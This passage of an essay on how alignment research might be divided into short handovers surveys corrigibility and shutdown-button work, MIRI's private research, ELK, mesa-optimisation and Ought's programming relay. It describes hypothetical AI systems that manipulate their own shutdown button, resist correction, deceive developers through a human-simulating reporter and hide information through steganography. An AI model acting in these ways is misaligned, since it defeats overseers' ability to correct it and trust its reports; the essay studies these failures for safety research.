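*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | not pressed; *a*] − E[*S* | pressed; *a*],

where E stands for the expected value. The agent then expects the same total in both cases. Soares and colleagues prove that until it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that believes nobody will. The commenter had noticed nearly the same thing about Armstrong's original proposal.

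This belief can lead the agent to violate the third condition. Suppose the agent's normal goal gives it 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10. The correction would therefore give the agent 10 on tails as well, so it builds the arm.

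The method also fails the fourth condition. An agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site will not make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that the machines obey a shutdown command. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the problem with the coin. They were less hopeful about the machinery problem, because that fault comes from how the method balances the two scores. Armstrong's own version avoids this fault, but his agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and may take bad gambles.

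They also saw a conflict between the fourth and fifth conditions. An agent that cares only about its normal goal will not use any resources to keep the button working, and they did not know how much it should use. Defining a safe shutdown was also hard, since an agent that stops in the middle of a construction project could endanger people nearby. They concluded that no solution yet existed and expected the eventual framework to "look nothing like" theirs.

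In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) had more success with a related problem, in which an agent manipulates the process that gives it new values. He reported a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to different utility functions.

### Who framed the problem, and what workshops could do with it

Koen Holtman, who has also written about corrigibility, credits the indifference method to Armstrong and considers the list of criteria the main historical contribution of the 2015 paper. The paper has no acknowledgements and does not say who proposed the criteria or how long it took to settle on them. Armstrong's report appeared about five years earlier, but nobody has published an account of the work in between like the one Garrabrant published for logical induction. The criteria could have come from a few meetings or from years of thought.

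Short attempts to define corrigibility more precisely did not get far. In the thread *I'm sure Eliezer has written about this previously, but why doesn't he think corrigibility is a natural stance?*, one researcher recalled suggesting at a social event in 2018 that a group work it out in two hours. Another replied that he and his colleagues had spent perhaps five hours on definitions in various meetings, without success. Their notes are not public, so nobody else can build on them. He did not think a few failed hours were much evidence that the problem was difficult. Nor do they show much about whether it needs continuous thought.

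MIRI also held workshops on the shutdown problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe them in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The participants included several mathematicians, one of them a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but nobody had a really good idea. The workshop of April 2013 had gone much better, perhaps because LaVictoire brought a partly working agent and a proof could settle whether a change improved it, whereas the shutdown problem had five conditions that might be impossible to satisfy together. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how long the shutdown workshops lasted or what the mathematicians tried, so it is hard to tell whether more time would have helped.

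Yudkowsky and Soares also found it surprisingly hard to explain the problem's purpose to outsiders, although the puzzle itself was easy to write down. Many readers saw the simple mathematics and concluded that MIRI expected real AI systems to be simple and mathematical. This resembles tsvibt's example of a formal proposal that leaves out the hope that motivated it.

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a forum post of September 2025, makes a more direct claim about private context. It paraphrases a sentence from an earlier draft of the supplement, which attributed MIRI's strong confidence that the problem is hard to "technical intuitions" gained from working on it. If so, the published arguments give only part of the reason for that confidence. But an outsider cannot tell whether such an intuition is sound or a shared mistake. One critic replied that the 2015 paper considered only agents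 that maximise expected utility, so its failures do not show that other designs would fail too.

Some later researchers have tried other designs. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* came out of a discussion about agents with incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. The 2015 paper had raised the possibility of abandoning utility maximisation, so its list of failures may have been a useful starting point for people who did not share MIRI's intuitions.

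Yudkowsky and Soares now somewhat regret presenting the problem as a choice between normal operation and shutdown. They wanted an AI system that could keep learning what people prefer without resisting or manipulating them. One reader of the supplement took the simpler shutdown problem at face value and within minutes thought of a way to let people switch an agent between two goals. A colleague then pointed him to Armstrong's papers, which described much the same method.

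## Research done in private or by one person over several years

Soares's argument implies that some researchers should withdraw for years and rebuild their field's concepts. MIRI came close to doing this. In 2017 it began a programme whose technical details it kept private. *2018 Update* (Soares, November 2018) announced that most new results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody decided to release them.

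### MIRI's closed research

Soares called the aim of the work "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. At ten, he could not see how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and he thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By 20 he had learned better concepts from later mathematicians, although he was a lesser mathematician than the people who invented them. Soares expected deconfusion to be serial, because people can clear up some confusions only after clearing up others.

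Soares's example of an unfinished concept is Michael Faraday's understanding of electromagnetism, which Faraday could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read them and expressed the same intuitions in a few equations. Soares uses the story to explain why MIRI need not publish its own rambling notes. But Maxwell was a newcomer who made the next advance from a written record, which we would not expect if the work depended on private context.

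Soares also argued that privacy would improve the research itself. MIRI's researchers worried that an insight about alignment might help others build more powerful AI, and many of them avoided ideas whose consequences they had not checked. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared. He added that early scientific work has often come from solitary or isolated people, perhaps because they could develop a new way of dividing up a phenomenon without repeatedly translating it into other people's terms.

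That last suggestion is a problem for short episodes, because a worker who must write a handover note every hour must also do this translating every hour. If putting a half-formed idea into existing words too early distorts it, even a careful note could harm the research. But Soares does not compare what the open and closed sessions produced, and he did not consider the gain in focus a major reason for the policy on its own.

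The programme was also less isolated than its secrecy suggests. Its researchers wrote software to test their intuitions and looked for a new basis for optimisation that would be easier to understand and direct than current machine learning. Soares said MIRI had previously needed recruits whose research taste matched its own extremely closely, but could now relax this requirement and make good use of engineers from many backgrounds. He therefore expected this work to depend less on a few people's private context than MIRI's earlier theoretical work had.

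Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly for the time they thought was left before AGI. Soares did not know whether it had failed because they had carried it out badly, because the domain was too difficult, or because the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work.

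This failure is very weak evidence against long private thought. Suppose a project this difficult has a 10 percent chance of success if privacy helps and a 5 percent chance if it doesn't. It would then fail 90 percent of the time in the first case and 95 percent in the second, so one failure lowers the odds that privacy helps by only about 5 percent. Outsiders also cannot see which ideas the team tried or how often one person handed a problem to another. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader was still asking for basic facts about undisclosed projects, such as how many hours of work they had taken. A MIRI employee replied that the organisation had not published an exhaustive list of its outputs, but that fear of speeding up AI was not the reason.

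Former MIRI staff have described drawbacks of its secrecy. Jessica Taylor, who supplied the continuity idea for logical induction, worked there from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), she writes that researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. In *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), she adds that secrecy seemed to take priority over a decent pace of research, and that staff lacked the information to judge whether it was justified.

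Both posts are mainly about a mental health crisis and the social circle around MIRI, and other people dispute parts of Taylor's account. She also left before the 2018 announcement, so the rules may have changed. But the history of logical induction shows how such a rule could hinder research. Under the rule Taylor describes, she could have helped with the proof only if an executive had noticed that her earlier work on reflective oracles was relevant to Garrabrant's gamblers.

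In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote after MIRI closed its agent foundations team that secretive research lacks the feedback that public research gets. His impression was that this slows the research significantly, though he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. Both sides could be partly right, because MIRI's secrecy freed researchers from explaining their ideas to outsiders but also put barriers between colleagues. During the pandemic, many of its researchers lived together in quiet rural places, more isolated from the outside world but in closer contact with each other, and MIRI reported that coordination and research felt faster.

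### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant's public work from the same period is easier to examine. He explained in AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an interview on an AI safety research podcast, that he had come to think logical induction relied on a notion of time he did not understand. He wanted to derive time from something more basic.

In 2020 he developed *Cartesian frames*, a way of describing agents that does not assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. In a frame, the agent's choice and the environment's choice together determine the state of the world. He finished late that year but was still dissatisfied, because he had assumed that the two choices could vary separately without explaining why. His attempt to explain that assumption led to finite factored sets, which he presented in the first half of 2021 and published that September in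 *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021).

The theory is a response to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who showed how to infer causes from statistics by drawing arrows between variables. In slides for a talk, Garrabrant objected that Pearl's method starts from "a given collection of variables", and that choosing those variables is much of the work of inferring causes.

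Suppose each card in a pack is numbered 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Whatever its number, it is blue with probability 0.8 and green otherwise. Call a card "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. A card numbered 0 is grue with probability 0.2, and a card numbered 1 with probability 0.8, so someone who records only number and grueness will see a strong connection between them. But she can work out each card's colour from those two facts, and will then find that colour and number are independent. That independence is a reason to treat number and colour as basic and grueness as derived.

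A *factored set* is a set of possibilities described by factors, such as number and colour, where each combination of values is one possibility. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. One variable comes before another, in Garrabrant's sense, if its history is part of the other's. The number comes before grueness because the history of grueness contains both number and colour, while the number's own history contains only the number. Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories share no factors.

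The method has to ignore coincidences. If half the cards were numbered 1, grueness would also be independent of colour, and nobody could tell from the statistics whether number or grueness was more basic. Garrabrant said on AXRP that this was an awkward gap, because someone with no other information may well assign equal probabilities.

In the same interview, he said that isolation had been good for his research. He had mostly thought alone for the past year. Before that, he had sometimes made the mistake of averaging his views with those of the people around him. He said that colleagues give useful feedback, but that this can make ideas flow less freely. He had no similar year of close collaboration for comparison, and he thought he might want to work with others again.

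The step from Cartesian frames to factored sets took months rather than years, but it depended on earlier work. Garrabrant's dissatisfaction with Cartesian frames is a good example of private context that helps invention. Because of it, he knew which assumption to question, although nothing in the mathematics was wrong. He could explain the dissatisfaction in a few sentences at the time of the interview, but by then he had the theory that resolved it. The interview doesn't show whether he could have written an equally useful note in late 2020.

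He had worked out much of a more abstract version of the theory in category theory, but he kept changing it and could not finish, so he published an elementary version that readers could follow with little background. To test the theory's novelty without relying on a judgement of taste, he counted the ways to factor a set of each size and searched for the resulting sequence in an online encyclopedia of about 300,000 integer sequences. He was surprised to find that it was not listed.

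Other people soon began working on finite factored sets. In *Finite Factored Sets LW transcript with running commentary*, Ramana Kumar says he was already formalising the results in HOL, a system for checking proofs by computer, as he had done for Cartesian frames. Magdalena Wache wrote an illustrated introduction and later worked with Garrabrant and four others to extend the theory. Two of the six had university posts in Amsterdam, Frankfurt and Copenhagen.

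In *Factored Space Models* (2024), Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues study variables that other variables determine exactly. The temperature of a gas, for example, depends only on the energies of its particles. Suppose a thermometer shows the temperature plus a random error. Anyone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the reading from the particles, and anyone who knows every particle's energy learns nothing more about it from the temperature. Under the rules for Pearl's graphs, these two facts would make the reading independent of both the temperature and the particles, which is false. The paper gives a test for independence that handles such cases, with a proof that two variables pass it exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent.

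### Infra-Bayesianism

MIRI named Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, the latter by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, as its most interesting public work of 2020. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner spreads its probability over hypotheses, each of which gives probabilities for everything it might observe. But a reasoner that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so all its hypotheses of this kind may be false. Kosoy and Appel wanted a theory of learning that still works in that case.

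Their solution lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. One hypothesis might be that every second digit in a sequence is 0, with no claim about the others. Formally, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set. The agent will bet on the digits it can predict but refuse an even bet on any other digit, because in the worst case it would lose.

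The framework also neatly handles Newcomb's problem, the puzzle of the predictor and the two boxes. Kosoy and Appel treat any case in which the prediction is wrong as infinitely good, so an agent that prepares for the worst case can ignore wrong predictions. Its worst case is $1 million if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes one.

In 2017, Kosoy published a paper on forecasting with incomplete hypotheses, and the first infra-Bayesian posts followed in August 2020. The central idea therefore took at least three years to reach that form, though she also worked on other problems. The early posts were long and technical, with proofs in separate posts. They recorded a great deal, but few people could learn the theory from them quickly.

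The main obstacle for a newcomer to this research is the time it takes to absorb the earlier work. Better explanations can reduce that time. Adam Shimi published a guide in early 2021, and Brittany Gelb wrote a more systematic introduction in 2025. But much of the new theory has still come from the original researchers. In 2025, for example, Appel and Kosoy published bounds on how much an agent loses while it learns which partial hypotheses to rely on.

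### Natural abstraction and natural latents

Wentworth, who doubted that people could divide up most hard problems, has developed his own theory largely through short public posts. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many different minds will form roughly the same concepts, because the same summaries of the world are useful to all of them. If the hypothesis is right, researchers could hope to find counterparts of human concepts inside an AI system. He began writing about abstraction around 2019, and in late 2023 he and David Lorell presented a simpler mathematical form of the idea, the *natural latent*.

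Suppose two people copy the same phone number, and each adds her own doodles. The number is a natural latent for the two pages because anyone can read it off either page alone, and once you know it, you can't learn anything more about one page from the other.

Suppose another observer explains the connection between the pages with some concept *M* of her own, so that once *M* is known, the pages are independent. If *M* left any doubt about the telephone number, reading one page would settle it and reveal something about the other page, so the pages would not be independent. *M* must therefore already determine the number. The observer may use quite different concepts, but anyone who knows how they work can translate them into the number.

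This proof is short because it assumes the conditions hold exactly. In real cases they hold only approximately, so the theory has to show that small departures from them cause only small errors in translation. That is harder to prove, and other people have found mistakes in the attempts. In 2025 Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that a recent result by Wentworth and Lorell about approximate latents was wrong. Lorell soon published a similar result that used a different measure of error.

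Two years earlier, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner had reviewed the programme as a whole. They collected results from many posts, restated the proofs more carefully, and argued that the theorems did not yet support several of Wentworth's main claims. Lang later co-wrote the 2024 paper on factored spaces, so at least one outsider learned two of these programmes well enough to do original work connected with them.

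The short posts skipped steps and didn't make clear how the results fitted together. Readers had to work these things out themselves, so the ideas spread more slowly. Outsiders still found errors that the originators had missed, but these were in the mathematics, which is easier to check than the claim that natural latents are the right account of human concepts.

### What other people took over

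In all three programmes, other people explained results, checked proofs or corrected errors. It is harder to find a stranger who developed the next new framing from the written record without the originator's help. That fits the idea that originators have some unwritten knowledge of where to go next.

A more mundane explanation is that a newcomer who understands a theory well enough to extend it will probably write to its inventor, and the two may then publish together, as Wache and Garrabrant did. We can't tell from their joint paper how much she could have done from the posts alone. In any case, few people have tried to extend these theories. In his AXRP interview, Garrabrant listed several projects for others, including an infinite version of factored sets and a computer search for new examples. He could describe each in a sentence or two because the basic framework was settled. His account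 of how he had reached the framework was longer, and it began with a feeling that something was not quite right.

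## Research organised as proposals and counterexamples

Christiano gave each worker in his imagined tree very little time. By 2021 he was also dividing his own research into short steps. He would propose a way to train an AI system, then try to tell a plausible story in which the system deceived its developers or resisted correction. If he could, he changed the proposal or looked for a new one. If he couldn't, he filled in more details until the proposal or the story broke down.

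A story used as a counterexample has to be consistent, but it does not have to be likely. In one such story, an AI system predicts events by simulating the world atom by atom. Christiano noticed that this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He then gave the system a less detailed but still unfamiliar model of the world, and the proposal failed in the same way, so he went back to improving it.

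He expected to work quickly this way, because finding one failure story is often easier than working out how an algorithm behaves in practice. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent. He thought an unsuccessful search would probably still produce something useful, such as a simple case that defeats every known proposal.

The method seems well suited to short episodes, because each cycle can be recorded in a few sentences that give an idea and the reason it fails. But somebody has to decide which stories of failure count. One critic felt that a single worry, that nobody can fully control what a model learns, would defeat every proposal. Christiano answered that he wanted a description of how something bad happens, not a general reason for concern. The critic thought Christiano had a better-defined sense of a valid story and would therefore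 get more out of the method. That sense is private context, though his worked examples convey some of it.

### A diamond in a vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) applied the method to one problem at length. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a young organisation that Christiano led.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of it, the *predictor*, uses the camera's video so far and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and the system carries out the plan whose video they rate highest. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows it still in place, and the predicted video would look perfect.

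To predict that video, the predictor must somehow represent the screen. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is to train another part, the *reporter*, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" A speaker in tsvibt's dialogue about honesty proposed a reporter of this kind. Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a way to train the reporter as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a possible world in which that method produces a dishonest reporter.

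The builder first suggests training the reporter on easy cases, in which people can see what happened, and hoping that it will also be honest in hard ones. The breaker points out that two different reporters would do well on the easy cases. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe. If people label 10,000 easy videos without a mistake, both reporters get every one right, but when the thief uses the screen, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If people make even a few mistakes in the labels, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

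Next, the builder asks a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the videos herself. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. She exploits one while an observer checks three others and notices nothing, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred. This reporter agrees with every label but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

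The builder then proposes that AI assistants teach people the missing physics, using methods that divide the work into subtasks, as HCH does. The breaker answers that training a predictor may be a far more efficient way to acquire such knowledge than anything resembling science. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs only slightly more resources than training the predictor alone, and with those resources people might never catch up with the predictor.

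The builder proposes that people adopt whichever model of the world predicts best. The breaker answers that this model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", in which case people could not use it to answer the question.

This last exchange eliminated a strategy and led the report to a narrower problem, *ontology identification*, which is how to match the concepts in an AI system's model of the world with those in a human one. The human simulator's answers in training look the same as the translator's, so most of the remaining proposals try to penalise the simulator for how it works. For example, the builder suggests penalising a reporter that waits for the final video, which the predictor works out last. The breaker imagines a thief who tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal anything. The tampering settles what people will believe before it is settled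 whether the diamond will disappear, so the simulator can answer before the translator does.

None of the report's proposals clearly solved the problem. Its authors hoped that by the end of 2022 they would have either made significant progress towards a solution or understood clearly why the problem was hard.

A reader can follow each exchange in minutes, but the exchanges had to come roughly in this order because each proposal responds to the failure of the one before. Christiano and colleagues write that, over the previous ten years, many researchers had identified problems similar to the one they started with. The Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report* describes the main contribution as a range of possible approaches and a more precise account of the difficulty.

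Christiano took about as long to reach the problem. Ten years earlier, he had felt fairly hopeless about finding an alignment method that would work in every plausible case. He then worked through a series of ideas, including AI assistants that help people judge other systems, and reached ontology identification when he saw what was wrong with a later idea. He thought much of this progress was rediscovering what other people knew, or answering questions that mattered to him only because of how he thought about the subject. A newcomer with a good summary might therefore have needed much less time.

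### The contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to take the builder's side. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a strategy earned $5,000 if it survived every counterexample published so far. ARC offered $50,000 for a strategy it had not considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. If ARC received several similar entries, it could publish a counterexample to them, which later entries had to survive. The contest therefore resembled a relay with public notes, except that entrants could ask ARC questions by email and in comments.

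The deadline was 15 February, less than three months after the report came out. ARC judged the early entries separately. Its *ELK first round contest winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people by mid-January, with $70,000 going to eight of them. The contest drew 197 proposals in all, according to ARC's *ELK prize results*. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

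Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have won $15,000 in the first round, but he could not compete because he sat on ARC's board. He estimated he had spent 20 to 30 hours on the problem. He was not excited about his ideas as progress on alignment, but he thought he now understood the report well enough to find small faults in it. ARC, which then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu, ran the contest mostly to find people it might hire, according to *Consider trying the ELK contest*, so this understanding was close to what it wanted.

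Many entrants had the same ideas. ARC listed 16 winning people or teams under a single strategy, which rewards the reporter when another AI system finds its answers useful. In the version that Varma and Kumar wrote with Victoria Krakovna, the predictor has to rely on the reporter's output. A human simulator would leave out things the predictor needs, so the predictions would get worse.

The counterexample was steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent-looking text. The reporter could give the answers a person would expect and encode the missing information in its choice of words. Entrants tried to prevent this by restricting the reporter to a few possible answers and requiring the answers to be consistent. ARC replied that the video would still leave some facts undetermined, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The reporter could make up answers to questions about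 those facts and use the answers as a code.

Sam Marks won a prize for a different idea, which was to penalise answers that jump when the events barely change. For example, a thief might raise the screen in one second, then in half a second in the next theft, then in a quarter. By the tenth theft, raising it takes 1/512 of a second and falls between two frames of the video. The human simulator then switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe", although almost nothing about the theft has changed. ARC objected that the predictor might store its beliefs as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence hardly changes the text but reverses its meaning, so an honest translator's answers would have to jump too.

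ARC found some of the perspectives, tricks and counterexamples new, but at a high level most entries explored approaches it had already considered. It was surprised by how much they converged. No entry won more than $20,000. The entries added detail to ARC's framing rather than replacing it, in line with the rules. The rules allowed prizes for clarifying other aspects of the problem, but gave entrants little reason to propose a different problem.

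The contest is still better evidence about handovers than the histories of logical induction or program cooperation, where the successors had usually talked with the originator. Within weeks, many people who started from a written report reached roughly the point ARC had reached, and a few went slightly further. Some winners, such as Demski, were hardly newcomers. ARC also admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls" in choosing the winners, so the judges relied on more than the written rules.

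### What ARC and others did next

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* kept the diamond example but changed the approach. It proposes detecting when the predictor forecasts a visible diamond for an unusual reason, rather than translating the predictor's concepts. By its own description, the post is informal and not meant for many readers, so the written record at this stage was probably a poor handover note.

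The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also published a paper on formalising the "presumption of independence", the habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a connection. ARC called this open problem central to its approach to ELK. The aim was the same, but the task had changed from designing a training method to finding a formal account of a kind of reasoning. A builder and a breaker can still work on that, as Garrabrant and his critics did with uniform coherence. But the breaker can no longer simply describe a world in which the AI system lies, so the game with the vault describes only one stage of ARC's research well.

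The vault problem spread beyond ARC. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits the report with identifying the problem and treats it as a question of how to find out what trained models believe. In this case, at least, another organisation could take up a framing that ARC had written down.

### Mesa-optimisation

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the most widely used framing from this period in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They asked what happens when training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. They called such a model a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word they give as the opposite of "meta", and called the training process the *base optimizer*.

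In their example, developers train an agent to reach doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent may learn to reach doors or to reach red things. The two goals produce the same behaviour until the agent is in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. The *outer alignment* problem is to make the training objective match what the developers want, and the *inner alignment* problem is to make the goal inside the model match the training objective. Similarly, developers cannot use good results in training to tell the direct translator from the human simulator.

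Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse contributed equally, and Garrabrant was the fifth author. They thanked more than a dozen people for comments, including Christiano, Demski and Armstrong. According to the host's introduction to a 2021 AXRP interview with Hubinger, he had also worked with Christiano as an intern at OpenAI.

Much of the framing was older than the paper. Researchers already talked about "optimization daemons", an idea from discussions of how evolution produced humans. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace that term because they thought it made people imagine something too human. Someone else had proposed the word "mesa". They also built on the "reward-result gap" from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which is the difference between the objective developers train an agent on and the one it appears to pursue.

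"Risks from Learned Optimization" mainly made the idea precise. Under its definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything. Hubinger said on AXRP that a definition based on behaviour would have made it much harder to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer, since training favours some internal structures over others. He and his co-authors acknowledged a weakness in their definition, which is that they did not know whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent goal.

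The paper by Hubinger and colleagues appeared on 5 June 2019, according to its submission record. The software directory Ecosyste.ms dates the online folder for its text to 12 February, so the writing took at least 16 weeks. The dates don't show how long the group had been thinking about the subject. But because several people wrote the paper, it is a counterexample to the picture of one person rebuilding a field's concepts alone. They also tried to rely less on context that only they shared. Hubinger said that they set out to define many terms, and they added a glossary explaining what each one meant in the paper.

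### Three months to find a new agenda

Refine was a more direct attempt to produce new framings quickly. The company Conjecture hosted this paid three-month programme in London from August to October 2022. Its organiser, Adam Shimi, wanted to help people become conceptual alignment researchers with "their own radically different agendas", rather than add researchers to established approaches.

By that standard, Refine succeeded with none of its five participants, Shimi reports in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing work. Another was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. The group had published about 25 posts, and Shimi expected most or all of its members to contribute to the field eventually.

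He blamed the mix of participants and the way the programme began, not the three-month limit. He had advertised mainly in communities already close to alignment, so he had no chance of finding, say, a linguist or a sociologist. Every participant also fell short on at least one trait he considered necessary, such as generating their own ideas or tolerating the difficulties of independent research. He thought the programme should have begun with a quick tour of the field and more practice at finding flaws in models of alignment. He believed participants did come to understand the problem deeply, but could have done so sooner.

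Five people are too few to show much. If each had a 10 percent chance of finding a radically new agenda in three months, all five would fail 59 percent of the time. With a 30 percent chance each, they would all fail about 17 percent of the time. The result makes high success rates unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the programme was too short or recruited the wrong people.

Shimi did not run a second group. He had come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it leaves the next generation to work out what would solve alignment. He preferred to work on that question himself, and other programmes were also training conceptual researchers by then.

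### Does somebody have to supply the framing first?

An obvious objection to ARC's example is that short cycles work only once somebody has decided what to propose and what counts as failure. AFFINE, a month-long seminar on alignment theory held for thirty people in 2026, was designed around this concern. Its organisers argue that, in a field without settled concepts, people who must quickly produce work that others can assess have to accept a framing too early. They told participants not to aim for anything they could make significant progress on in a month. Participants rated the seminar highly, but the ratings don't show whether it produced better framings than a programme with deadlines would have.

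The contest supports the reply. Christiano and Xu had spent far longer on the problem than the entrants, whose many short attempts mostly led to ideas ARC had already explored. Refine is also consistent with the reply, but it is weak evidence.

But the reply treats framing and solving as separate stages, and the ELK report doesn't fit that division. The report starts with a tampered camera and arrives at ontology identification through a series of proposals that couldn't be fixed. On a larger scale, Christiano reached the vault problem in much the same way, by noticing what was wrong with his earlier ideas. Making proposals and finding counterexamples changed the framing as well as testing solutions within it. Unlike the contest entrants, Christiano was free to drop the original question and had several years in which to do so.

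That suggests a long serial chain of reasoning, since he could not have found the flaws in the later ideas before somebody had proposed them. It is less clear that one person had to do it all. His description of each failure was short enough to hand to someone else, but he also decided which failures deserved a new research direction and which needed only a repair, and the reports explain those choices much less fully. Despite their doubts about quick results, AFFINE's organisers want to teach the builder-breaker method at future seminars.

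## What happened when people worked in short turns

Christiano could remember his earlier proposals when he wrote each new one. Ought, the nonprofit on whose board he sat, tested what happens when nobody on a project can remember the earlier work. In its most direct test, each person worked on a problem for ten minutes and then passed it to a stranger.

### A relay of programmers

From September to November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered for the relay, which Ben Goldhaber ran for Ought. They worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need some mathematics and a short program. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player saw only the problem and left notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. After ten minutes, another player, who had not seen any of this work before,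 took over. The chain ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could check.

The problems would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes alone. The volunteers started 40 of them, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four.

The 48 hours of work averaged 72 minutes, or about seven turns, for each of the 40 problems. But one problem took 41 turns, while 15 had chains of five players or fewer and so got at most 50 minutes each. Someone working alone who stopped after 50 minutes would also have left many of these problems unsolved.

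The short time spent on each problem explains only part of the result. Suppose a competent player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes per problem, with the times spread evenly across that range. In 72 minutes per problem, that player would solve about 30 of the 40. If handing over made every problem take 2.7 times as long, 72 minutes would be enough for only four. The real figure could be quite different, since the effort was uneven and the players were not equally able. But a relay that was two or three times slower than one person could have produced a result that looks like almost complete failure.

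In an interim report, Ought noted that some participants could not have solved the problems even on their own. Participants also needed several attempts to learn that it was often better to prepare the next person's turn than to try to make more progress themselves, and most of the volunteers worked on only a few problems.

### An inherited bug and ten pages of notes

The 41 players in the chain spent nearly seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made substantial progress, but their program still had an error when the last player left. The program used a row of true-or-false marks to track a number's digits, and one line wrongly set the mark for the first digit to false.

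A programmer working alone can trace a wrong answer back through code she remembers writing, but each relay player had only ten minutes and had to understand the problem, the method and the program before she could look for a fault. She could use Project Euler to check whether the answer was wrong, but not to find the mistake. As one remedy, Ought suggested writing tests for parts of a problem, so that an error would show up near its source.

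The notes could also be a burden. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the notes took the whole turn. The participant made the most progress when somebody had left a definite task. On one problem about prime numbers, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime. Writing it took ten minutes and did not require understanding the rest of the problem.

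Some players tried to improve the notes by using brackets and crossed-out text to show what a newcomer could skip. On one problem, players spent several turns tidying the document and listing next steps. Rewriting the notes fixed the imaginary relay described earlier, but Ought did not test whether regular rewriting would have helped in its own relay. A reader later suggested testing this by having one player in every few do nothing but organise the notes.

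### Two accounts of the relay

Wentworth, who cited the relay in his argument against dividing up hard problems, had heard from a participant that the shared document was mostly useless and people kept repeating each other's work. The participant said that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched Ought's own write-up.

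It matches the parts about messy notes and wasted turns. But Goldhaber and his co-author Owain Evans also described three attempts at a problem called Prize Strings in which players quickly built on earlier work and got the right answer. A chain of seven people made significant progress on another problem without finishing it. On a third, the players' answer was wrong by only 0.00000001. Work accumulated in these cases, even though the attempts at two of the three problems count as failures.

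Goldhaber and Evans found the relay less efficient than one person working alone, but they drew no firm conclusion from the numbers because they had not run a rigorous comparison and thought players might improve with practice. Goldhaber later said he could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software had caused the difficulty.

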